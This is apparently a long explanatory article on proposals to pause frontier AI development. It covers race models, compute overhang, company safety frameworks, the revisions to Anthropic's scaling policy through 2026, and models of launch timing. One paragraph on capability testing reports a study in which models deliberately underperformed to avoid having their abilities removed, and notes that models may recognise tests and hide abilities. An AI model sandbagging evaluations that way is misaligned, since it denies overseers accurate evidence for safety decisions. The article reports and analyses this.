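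Inspectors could verify a pause without revealing the information that is dangerous in the model, which is how close a rival is to winning. They would report whether the rival had stopped. Some inspections might reveal both, so it matters what inspectors can see and what they pass on. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest that friendlier teams could agree to take more precautions than they would in a race, and that secrecy can hinder the trust this requires.

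In the model, no team can stop, and the teams differ only in capability. Removing one usually makes the others safer, but opponents of a unilateral pause worry that the most careful team would be the one to drop out.

### Losing the lead to less careful developers

Belrose expected a realistic pause to cover only some Western countries. She predicted that the least cautious researchers would work for laboratories elsewhere, that illegal laboratories would rent foreign chips, and that governments outside the pause would invest heavily to get ahead. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, so even a pause by several leading companies would leave most of the necessary hardware with other organisations.

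The surgical pause is partly a response to this. Alexander reasoned that if Western developers were about to build dangerous AI and China was two years behind, they could pause for just under two years and still finish first. But nobody may know how large the lead is or when the danger is near. Zach Stein-Perlman, another participant, told Alexander that he worried less about Chinese values than about having more leading laboratories, which would make it harder to coordinate near the end of the race. He also worried that the United States might end a pause early if it saw China catching up.

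Grace offered a reason why slowing down could help even if a rival does not slow down. In one of her models, a player divides its effort between building AI and making it safe, while its opponent puts all its effort into building. If the player works only on safety, its chance of winning falls from 50% to zero, but the opponent gets half the benefit of that safety work. Without the safety work, unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The player does best by working only on safety, even though its opponent is more likely to use the AI badly, because making the opponent's AI safer is worth more than a chance of winning with unsafe AI.

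The result of the two-lab game depends on the assumption that one lab's pause does nothing to reduce the danger if the other continues. If pausing reduced the expected loss by more than the one point the lab gives up, the lab should pause even alone. A lab might achieve this by publishing safety research, but only if its rival used the research.

In 2023, the disagreement about a pause that includes rival countries was mostly about precedents. Gerald Monroe, commenting on Belrose's essay, argued that no country had given up a technology as powerful and profitable as AI in the last 150 years, and that the great powers had built thousands of nuclear weapons despite knowing the danger. Manheim replied that treaties had limited both the size of those arsenals and the number of countries that had them, and that the world had also banned CFCs, useful but ozone-destroying chemicals once common in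 refrigerators.

The CFC ban is encouraging, but industry could switch to substitutes, and nobody knows of a substitute for the most capable AI. The nuclear treaties are a closer comparison, and they mostly limited weapons that the great powers already had. Manheim later said Monroe had convinced him that a full moratorium would be harder than he had thought. Alexander argued more modestly that governments could negotiate a treaty and sign it only if enough others did, so doubts about China are no reason to avoid talks. If American companies agreed among themselves to pause, a court could treat the agreement as an illegal restriction on output, as Lawfare explains.

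### Open-weight models

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot withdraw it or stop people from modifying it. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier. If that lag held and only the leading companies paused, people could run models with abilities similar to those companies' models on their own computers about a year later.

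This is a good objection to a long pause by a few companies. It is weaker against a limit on training compute that applies to everyone, since open models have to be trained too, and large training runs need many chips. Open developers may also progress more slowly without new frontier models to learn from. But any pause comes too late if a downloadable model already has a dangerous ability. A trigger meant to keep such an ability out of general use has to take effect before anyone publishes the weights, and preferably before anyone trains the model. If the ability already exists in a closed model, a shorter pause could still give people time to prepare, for example by fixing the software flaws the model can find.

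### Overhang

An overhang is unused potential, such as chips or better algorithms, that builds up during a pause and could cause a sudden jump in capability afterwards. Belrose thought this was one of the worst effects of a pause. Like OpenAI, she wanted developers to learn from gradually stronger systems, and a jump might leave them with a system too capable to correct. The pause proposed in the 2023 letter was open to this objection because it would have stopped training runs while chip makers kept improving their products.

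Belrose assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would keep doubling every two and a half years, as it had between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much computing power after ten years, but only about 1.3 times as much after one year and 1.15 times as much after six months. If cheaper chips were the only cause of an overhang, a short pause would create a small one.

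Spending has grown much faster than this. Anthropic's spending on compute is increasing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A company that sustained this growth during a one-year pause would end with four times its original compute budget. Growth might slow, because some of the money is for training new models and investors could lose interest. But the company would still need chips to serve its customers, and it could later use many of them for training.

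Better algorithms could also add to the overhang. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates that the training compute later developers need to match a given ability falls by a factor of about 60 each year, though this figure is disputed. Some of that progress comes from experiments that a strict pause would stop, so progress would probably be slower during a pause, even if the estimate is accurate for normal times.

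A better-known estimate comes from Epoch AI's September 2026 study of AI costs, which found that since 2023 the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at five- to tenfold a year, and an earlier Epoch AI analysis found a range of ninefold to 900-fold, depending on the benchmark and the score.

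The 13-fold figure measures the fall in the price of using a model, not of training one, so it doesn't show that a one-year pause would create a 13-fold overhang. Developers lower the price of use by training smaller models that match older large ones, running models more efficiently and accepting lower profits. They sometimes spend more on training to get a model that is cheap to run. A rapid fall in the price of an old ability therefore doesn't show how much more capable a new model would be.

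The rapid fall in prices does matter for a pause that covers only training. Belrose predicted that existing models would keep getting stronger as computing became cheaper, because users could afford to let them try many ideas and check their own work. The falling prices make this more plausible, but some of the fall comes from new models, so prices would probably drop more slowly if nobody could train any.

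The size of the jump also depends on how the pause ends. Suppose that training compute normally grows fourfold a year and that a one-year pause leaves it four times below the trend. If regulators then let it grow eightfold a year, developers would catch up in two years. Belrose is right that catching up requires faster growth than normal for a while. Regulators could avoid this by allowing only fourfold growth, but they would then have to enforce a limit on companies that owned chips they could not fully use. Stein-Perlman's worry about a pause that ends early also applies here, because a government in a hurry to catch up with a rival would be unlikely to lift the limit slowly.

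### Safety research that needs current models

Belrose also argued that a pause would hold back the research it was supposed to make time for. Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, had little to experiment on before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. She thought the theories from that period had been of little use and sometimes misleading. Since then, developers had used human feedback to turn language models that were hard to control into helpful assistants. She expected researchers to return to armchair theorising during a pause, because they would be unable to test their ideas on anything stronger than GPT-4.

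Rafael Harth replied that the failure of earlier theories doesn't show that the newer methods work. Training an AI to behave well might only teach it to play a nicer character, without changing the goals it would pursue if it had more power. Belrose thought this was unlikely, because developers can inspect and change every connection in a neural network, and training would tend to remove a secret plan that did nothing to improve the model's performance. The two sides could not settle this in 2023 because they disagreed about what the good behaviour of existing models showed.

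Alexander's more practical answer was that the few alignment researchers he had asked said they still had plenty of work to do with GPT-4, though he admitted that this was a very small sample. Chain-of-thought monitoring supports Belrose's argument, since a strict pause at GPT-4 might have delayed it.

Even so, her objection is mainly about timing. Grace had accepted in 2022 that if developers can delay only for a limited time, it might be better to do so later, when safety researchers have more advanced systems to study. A pause in late 2026 would give those researchers models far stronger than GPT-4, so they would have much more to learn before they ran out of useful experiments. It would not resolve Yudkowsky's worry that lessons from weaker systems will fail on stronger ones.

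### A pause that never ends

Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI warned in the debate that a temporary pause could become permanent. According to Alexander, Barnett's examples included the ban on above-ground nuclear tests, several bans on genetic engineering, and rules so strict that they almost ended the construction of nuclear power plants. In another case, Germany responded to the 2011 Fukushima accident with a three-month suspension of its plan to extend the lives of its nuclear plants, and then decided to close them all.

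A pause can also end before a lasting agreement replaces it, as the pause in nuclear testing did. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958 without a treaty, and the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. A lasting ban came only with a 1963 treaty, which still allowed underground tests, which were harder to detect. The pauses on recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research ended after scientists or officials agreed on rules for resuming. These cases suggest that a pause is more likely to be temporary if people expect specific rules to replace it.

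Barnett and Belrose feared that a lasting pause would require something close to a world police state, because improving chips and algorithms would eventually let people train dangerous AI on ordinary computers. Belrose put the chance of tyranny at 30–40% if a global pause succeeded, far above her estimate of the risk from AI itself. Manheim objected that arms-control treaties had not produced a world government. Alexander agreed that a weak or unsigned treaty was much more likely than a dictatorship, since voters would not accept limits on their laptops. But he conceded that ordinary regulation can block an activity for decades, as housing rules have in California. Barnett replied that a ban on AI could not allow exceptions, since one country that permitted training would defeat it.

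The danger of tyranny is therefore greatest if a pause lasts until small computers are powerful enough to matter. A limit of a few years on training runs that need huge data centres would require far less surveillance. Some campaigners want a much longer pause. Holly Elmore, who was leading protests for a pause, told Alexander that it should last until alignment research or regulation had succeeded, and that it should keep people alive if alignment turned out to be impossible. She would accept a pause that never ended.

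### Benefits forgone

Everyone who would have gained from better AI loses something in a pause. As an example of societies holding back valuable technologies, Grace wrote that American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, while infections killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. If a vaccine would have worked, the ban also shows that caution can be deadly.

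Grace thought that slower progress towards general AI need not sacrifice most of the medical benefits, because researchers could keep applying existing methods to medicine and ageing. This argument is more convincing for a pause on frontier training than for one on all AI research, and it depends on how much of the benefit requires more general systems.

Alexander was more worried about a future without AI. He roughly guessed that if humanity never built advanced AI, there was a more than 50% chance it would be dead or in steep decline within a century, mainly because of engineered diseases and failing institutions. He still thought that short, carefully designed pauses could greatly improve the chance that AI goes well without adding much to those other dangers.

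## Company promises to stop at a capability threshold, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023, six months after the open letter, Anthropic promised a pause with a different trigger. It would keep training stronger models, but would stop if one became dangerous before the company had safeguards to match. OpenAI published a similar policy that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Policies that tie capability thresholds to safeguards are called frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework.

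### How a conditional pause works

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. In 2023, its models were at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed a low-level ability to act autonomously. Each higher level required stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights.

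Anthropic would test for the next level's abilities each time effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. It wanted the tests to give a warning while a model still needed six times as much effective compute to reach the threshold. A model that fell just short of triggering the warning at one test would have at most four times as much effective compute at the next, so it would still be below the threshold. If the safeguards were not ready when the warning came, Anthropic would pause training until they were.

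The promise therefore includes the condition for lifting the pause. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, emphasized this in his October 2023 essay *RSPs are pauses done right*. He argued that a general call to pause does not specify what would allow development to resume, while a responsible scaling policy (RSP) ties resumption to specific evidence of safety. He also thought RSPs were more achievable, because companies could adopt them first and governments could then make them compulsory.

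Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy who later joined Anthropic, called these promises "if-then commitments" in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure that ordinary users could not get that help from it, delaying the model if necessary. Karnofsky thought that people who disagreed about when, or whether, models would gain such abilities could still agree on what to do if they did. In 2023 he had written that he would choose a worldwide pause if it were up to him, but that he was less sure about a partial one.

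A conditional promise also suits a company that thinks the danger is small, because the company does not expect to have to act on it. Such promises are therefore easy to obtain, but signing one is weak evidence of what a company will do once stopping would hurt its business.

Advocates of a general pause replied that each company set its own thresholds, ran its own tests and judged the results, under a policy it could rewrite. In October 2023, Siméon Campos, the founder of SaferAI, which assesses AI companies' risk management, criticized Anthropic's policy on more technical grounds. He said firms in other dangerous industries first decide how likely and how severe a harm they will accept, then set their limits accordingly, but Anthropic had named worrying abilities without stating how much risk it would tolerate. He added that it had left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, so outsiders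 could not tell what would make it stop when stopping mattered most.

### What the companies promised

The early commitments differed in how firmly they required a halt:

| Commitment | Highest threshold | Promise at that threshold | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | ASL-4 and above, still undefined | Pause training until the matching safeguards are ready | Anthropic, with board approval for changes to the policy |
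| OpenAI, December 2023 | "Critical" risk in hacking, weapons, persuasion or autonomy | No further development while the risk remains critical after safeguards | OpenAI's leadership, on advice from an internal safety group; the board can overrule it |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | "Critical capability levels" in autonomy, biology, hacking and AI research | Put development or deployment on hold, or take other steps such as more precise tests | Google |
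| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | The point at which each company considers a severe risk intolerable | No development or deployment if safeguards cannot keep the risk below that point | Each company, with outside advice |

OpenAI made the clearest promise to halt. When it revised its framework in April 2025, it wrote that it would stop developing any model with a Critical ability until it had worked out what safeguards such a model needed. One Critical ability was speeding up AI research enough that a generation of progress took a fifth as long as in 2024. But OpenAI also dropped persuasion from the list of dangers that could trigger a halt. Google DeepMind's commitment was looser from the start, because it allowed the company to run a more precise test instead of pausing.

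The Seoul commitments covered the most companies. At a summit in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu AI, had agreed to publish frameworks. In the extreme case, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This is close to what the 2023 signatories wanted, except that each company decides for itself when a risk is intolerable. The commitments were voluntary, with no penalty for breaking them.

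By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, which SaferAI researchers graded in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They gave each framework a percentage score on 65 weighted criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs its own decisions. For each score, the researchers quoted the relevant text and suggested improvements. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

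The promise to pause "when necessary" scored so low because the researchers wanted each company to commit to pausing whenever it could not bring its safeguards up to a level it had set in advance. They found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like a pause, and left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, a gap Campos had criticized two years earlier. He co-wrote the study, so the agreement is unsurprising, but the study supports the criticism with quotations from each company.

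These grades rate the written frameworks, which may not predict whether a company would stop in an emergency. The researchers acknowledge this, and also that their scoring involves judgement. Their comparison with aviation also sets a high standard, since airlines had decades of accidents to learn from. Even so, outsiders can tell whether a company has broken its promise to pause only if the promise is precise.

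### When a rival has no safeguards

Companies also made exceptions for competition. From the beginning, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 it added that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones, since Anthropic would then add little to the danger. OpenAI reserved a similar right in April 2025. These exceptions follow the logic of the two-lab game, in which a lab gains nothing by stopping if it is sure its rival will continue.

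In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI had proposed a way for a company to pause without losing much of its lead, in *Coordinated Pausing*. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, and a developer whose model failed would pause some of its research and development. Other developers would learn of the failure and pause related work too. They would all study the capability, put precautions in place, and resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds.

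Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a coordinated pause. In the weakest, each developer decides whether to pause and faces public pressure if it doesn't. In the second, developers sign an agreement to pause. In the third, they all hire the same auditor and agree to stop if any of their models fails its tests. In the strongest, the law requires both the tests and the pause. They warn that an agreement between competitors to stop work might break antitrust law.

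Under their scheme, a failed test has much more serious consequences because every developer has to stop. A developer that ran its own tests would have a strong reason to make them easy or to hide a bad result, so the scheme works better with a shared auditor or a legal duty. News that a rival's AI has a dangerous new ability also partly reveals the rival's lead, which can make a race more dangerous, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. An auditor could reduce this problem by announcing which kind of work has to stop without saying whose model failed.

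No such agreement existed when Anthropic's models approached its higher thresholds.

### Anthropic drops its unilateral promise

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the old policy set out the safeguards the company would need at each capability level and committed it to pause if it could not provide them. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic thinks every developer should have to make a strong argument that catastrophe is unlikely for the most dangerous abilities, but it wrote of its industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

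Anthropic still promised to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. At first this meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Anthropic would delay if it had such a model, or was about to, and had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one too. It would also delay if there was strong evidence that every competitor that had such a model, or was about to, could make a strong safety argument. In that case, the delay would last until Anthropic's precautions were at least as good as theirs. If a competitor introduced a better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic would try to match it but would not necessarily delay.

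Neither promise applies if one careless competitor is close behind, which is what people usually mean by a race. Anthropic has also changed the condition for ending a delay. If it delays because it is ahead, it can resume once it no longer believes it has a significant lead, even if it still cannot show that its model is safe. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either promise applies.

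Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change. Its tests had been less conclusive than it had hoped, so it was hard to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had moved slowly and prioritised competitiveness and growth. Some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. On this last point, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable states from stealing a model was "currently not possible". A company that made this level of security a condition of further training might have to stop indefinitely while others carried on. Anthropic also told Business Insider that "heightened competition" had influenced the decision, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

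Anthropic says that its staff developed better filters against help with chemical and biological weapons because they had to comply with the older policy, and that it put the ASL-3 safeguards in place in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union began to require companies to publish them. The if-then commitment therefore changed Anthropic's behaviour while compliance was manageable, but the company withdrew it before reaching the levels where compliance might have meant a long halt.

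The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepted much of this account but objected that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would now rely on arguments it found reasonable. He added that the company had changed some requirements under the old policy when they became inconvenient. This criticism is hard to answer, because a promise to stop is mainly meant to bind a company when it would rather continue. If a company can drop the promise shortly before it applies, rivals and governments have less reason to rely on the next one.

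Anthropic's argument about competitors better supports refusing to stop alone than having no fixed trigger. The company could have promised to stop at a named threshold if specified rivals made the same promise. Its new commitment about competitors with strong safety measures is a partial step towards this, but Anthropic itself judges whether the rivals' safety arguments are good enough. In the long term, it would prefer outside bodies to decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments succeed.

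In place of the old commitments, Anthropic now publishes safety goals and regular risk reports. It describes the goals as ambitious but achievable public targets that do not bind it. One goal was to build an internal system that could find ways around its weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such flaws. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it reached this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Goals like this can speed up safety work, but missing one does not require the company to pause development.

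Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk report is adequate and whether development should continue. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and appoints some of its directors. The board and the trust must give explicit approval only when the company's case depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger other developers already pose. If a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, an independent reviewer must see the full version and publish an assessment.

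Anthropic revised this arrangement in April 2026, clarifying that it remained free to pause whenever it thought that appropriate and giving the trust the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, the company writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" to improve safety in other situations too. This kind of discretionary wording earned low marks in the SaferAI study. Staff also have less to check the statement against than before, because the company now has to show the complete risk report to at least 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance could read it. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December 2026.

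### What a test can show

A capability test is better at proving danger than at proving safety. A model that completes a dangerous task has the ability, but one that fails may either lack it or have it without the testers finding the right way to bring it out. Methods for bringing out an ability, known as elicitation, include letting the model reason in writing before it answers, giving it tools, and taking the best of many attempts.

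When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy, it found that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, such as having it reason in writing. It had also finished one round of tests three days late. More seriously, it had not designed the tests in one area to provide the sixfold margin it had promised for early warning, because it could not reliably predict how much stronger a model would become with more compute. Anthropic thought these lapses posed little risk. In October 2024 it dropped the fixed margin and extended the testing interval from three months to six.

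At the same time, Anthropic stopped waiting for a model to reach a fixed score and instead had to argue that each model was far enough below the threshold. This is a sensible response to weak elicitation, since doubt then leads to more safeguards, but it works only while there are tests that a model can still fail. By early 2026 Anthropic's models were passing most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, though the results did not prove that it was high either. Anthropic supported a large trial in a real laboratory to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

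The tests for automating AI research had the same problem. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold then in force, but admitted that reaching that conclusion required assessments "more subjective than we would like". METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had not adequately supported its wider claim that the risk from automated research was very low. By August, Anthropic's best tests based on set tasks were no longer informative because its models scored too close to the maximum, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

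A model that recognises a test may hide what it can do, and a conditional pause can give it a reason to. In a 2024 study by Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, some models deliberately did worse at arithmetic after reading that a high score would lead developers to remove some of their abilities. A low score is therefore weaker evidence when the model knows what a high score would lead to. The researchers set up this conflict on purpose, so the result doesn't show how often it happens in practice. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among the limitations of its analysis that the company's models might recognise tests more often than it believes, and might have stronger hidden abilities.

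Checks on whether safeguards are ready can also fail. The same blog post reports that Anthropic discovered an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen for help with weapons. A company that does not know a safeguard has failed will not stop, even if its capability tests work perfectly.

### The dispute over a factor of two

Even with good measurements, people can disagree about whether a model has crossed a loosely worded threshold. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is the clearest case. In version 3.0 it was the ability to compress two years of progress into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so in April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the overall rate at which AI capabilities improve. In July it admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize" and revised it again.

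A company's models can now meet the threshold in two ways. The first is that they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. In the second case, it must also be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress. AI tools that only prevented a slowdown would not count.

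In Anthropic's example of the doubling, developers normally use three times as much compute each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, which gives a ninefold gain in effective compute. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

In its public report in August 2026, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. In Anthropic's example, this would mean a gain of about 76-fold, instead of 81-fold at a factor of two. No existing measure of AI progress is precise enough to tell the two apart. The private report was also less definite than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes Anthropic as writing there that "it seems plausible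 we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

People with much the same evidence disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. It thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. The next day Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, used its public findings and the wording of Anthropic's policy to argue in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company appeared to have crossed it.

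Outsiders could not settle the question, because Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the company's reason as avoiding helping other developers move faster. That concern is real, since an account of how to speed up AI research could intensify the race, but the public cannot check the trigger without the evidence. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations, so publishing it might not have ended the disagreement.

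On 10 November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner, it based this on the overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was about a single model rather than the company's progress as a whole.

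A company that waits for clear proof may stop too late, because test scores improve only after the research behind them has happened. Anthropic admitted to investors that in the past it had noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. Acting on expectations can reduce this risk, but forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than test results, and Anthropic did not say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected from them.

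The 2023 approach would have required a halt if a threshold was reached without the matching safeguards. Version 3.4 requires a delay only in the two situations involving competitors, and Zinner reports that Anthropic was still working out the implications. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

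## How much risk would justify a delay

How much a delay would lower the risk of catastrophe matters more than how high the risk is, which is what people who debate a pause usually argue about. If AI has a 30% chance of killing everyone and another year of work would leave the chance at 30%, the year achieves nothing, although the risk might be a reason never to build the system. If the chance is 2% and a year of safety research would halve it, the year could save more people than would die because of the delay.

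### The break-even condition

Let p₀ be the probability of catastrophe if developers go ahead now, and p₁ the probability if they wait. Let V be the value of everything a catastrophe would destroy, and B the benefits people lose by waiting. Delay is worthwhile when

(p₀ − p₁) × V > B

Suppose that about 60 million people die each year, and that AI would start preventing all those deaths a year later if its development were delayed by a year. Suppose also that only the 8 billion people now alive count, and that they count equally. The delay would then lead to 60 million deaths, while extinction would kill 8 billion people. Since 60 million is 0.75% of 8 billion, the expected number of deaths would be the same with or without the delay if the delay cut the risk of extinction by 0.75 percentage points.

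The level of risk has a smaller effect. AI can save people only if it doesn't kill them first, so if the risk after waiting is 20%, a year's delay loses 80% of 60 million lives, and the break-even reduction in risk falls to 0.6 percentage points. A high risk also has further to fall. Halving a 20% risk removes ten points, while halving a 1% risk removes only half a point, which would not be enough to justify a year's delay.

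The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Fall in risk needed to justify one year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 points |
| AI would prevent half of all deaths | 0.375 points |
| AI would prevent a tenth of all deaths | 0.075 points |
| Future people together count for nine times as much as the living | 0.075 points |
| A 25% chance that the delay backfires and adds 2 points of risk | 1.67 points if it does not backfire |

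The original example assumes that AI would end death altogether, which favors going fast. The harm from a delay depends mainly on the share of deaths that AI would eventually prevent and nothing else would. The time new medicines would take to reach everyone matters little, since a one-year delay pushes the whole schedule back by a year.

Giving more weight to future generations makes delay easier to justify, but only up to a point. If they count for vastly more than the living, this year's deaths hardly affect the calculation, and the main danger of waiting is that something else, such as an engineered disease, wipes out humanity before AI can help prevent it. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) compares that danger with the risk from AI itself. In the model, it is best to launch once another year of safety work would reduce the risk from AI by no more than the risk that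 other causes add in that year. If those other causes had a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, a delay would have to cut the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points a year to be justified. Binder was surprised by how easily launching could be a rational gamble even at a risk of a few percent.

### Bostrom's model of when to launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness. He argues that refusing to build it is not a safe option, because everyone now alive will die without it.

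He begins with a choice between launching at once and never launching. The average person has about 40 years left to live. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

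This is true for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

These limits say little about a pause, because they leave out the option of waiting. Bostrom's next model includes it. Safety work lowers the risk by a constant proportion g each year, starting from p₀. The yearly death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. With r = −ln(1 − g), the delay that gives people the longest expected lives is

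t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. For example, if the risk starts at 20% and halves every year, r is 0.693 and the number in square brackets is 5.9, so the best delay is 2.6 years. By then the risk has fallen to about 3.4%, and waiting longer would cost more through ordinary deaths than it gained in safety. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these delays, among others:

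| Yearly fall in risk | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 95% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

If waiting achieves nothing, launching is the better choice in the model even at a 95% risk. Very fast progress also leads to short delays, because the work is soon done. The longest delays come when the risk is high and falls slowly but steadily.

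The model's delays are probably too short. Its constant death rate of 1/40 means that 200 million of 8 billion people die each year (2.5%), but Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year (0.8%). The constant rate is too high at first because most people now alive will die in old age, many years from now. Using today's death rate raises the best delay in the example from 2.6 years to about 4.3. If the risk fell by only 10% a year, the best delay would be about eight and a half years instead of eight months, assuming that the death rate reached 1% as today's population aged. Bostrom's conclusion that most delays should be modest therefore depends heavily on the simplifying assumption of a constant death rate.

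He also varies other assumptions. If people care less about years far in the future, the best launch date usually moves later, because the very long lives that AI might bring are worth less to them. At a 50% risk with no safety progress, a 3% yearly discount changes the answer from launching now to never launching. If life after the launch would be twice as good, the best date moves earlier again.

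In a more realistic version, researchers learn fastest just after the system is built, when they can study it directly. In one scenario, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about the first four months, 25% for the next year and 5% for the five years after that. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years. Bostrom advises reaching the capability quickly and then being ready to pause before full deployment. This resembles the surgical pause from the 2023 debate, and he likewise finds a pause most attractive when a leading developer uses up its own head start, because that kind of pause ends when a rival catches up.

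Bostrom finds that when the risk is uncertain, a rule that responds to safety tests does better than a fixed delay. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years, because the wait can end once the tests look good. This supports tying the end of a pause to evidence, provided that the tests are informative and decision-makers act on them.

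Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. A pause that comes too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to pause again when it would help. An exemption for national security might move the work into military programmes, which could have less democratic oversight. The break-even condition can include these risks, as in the last row of the first table, but nobody has good estimates of them.

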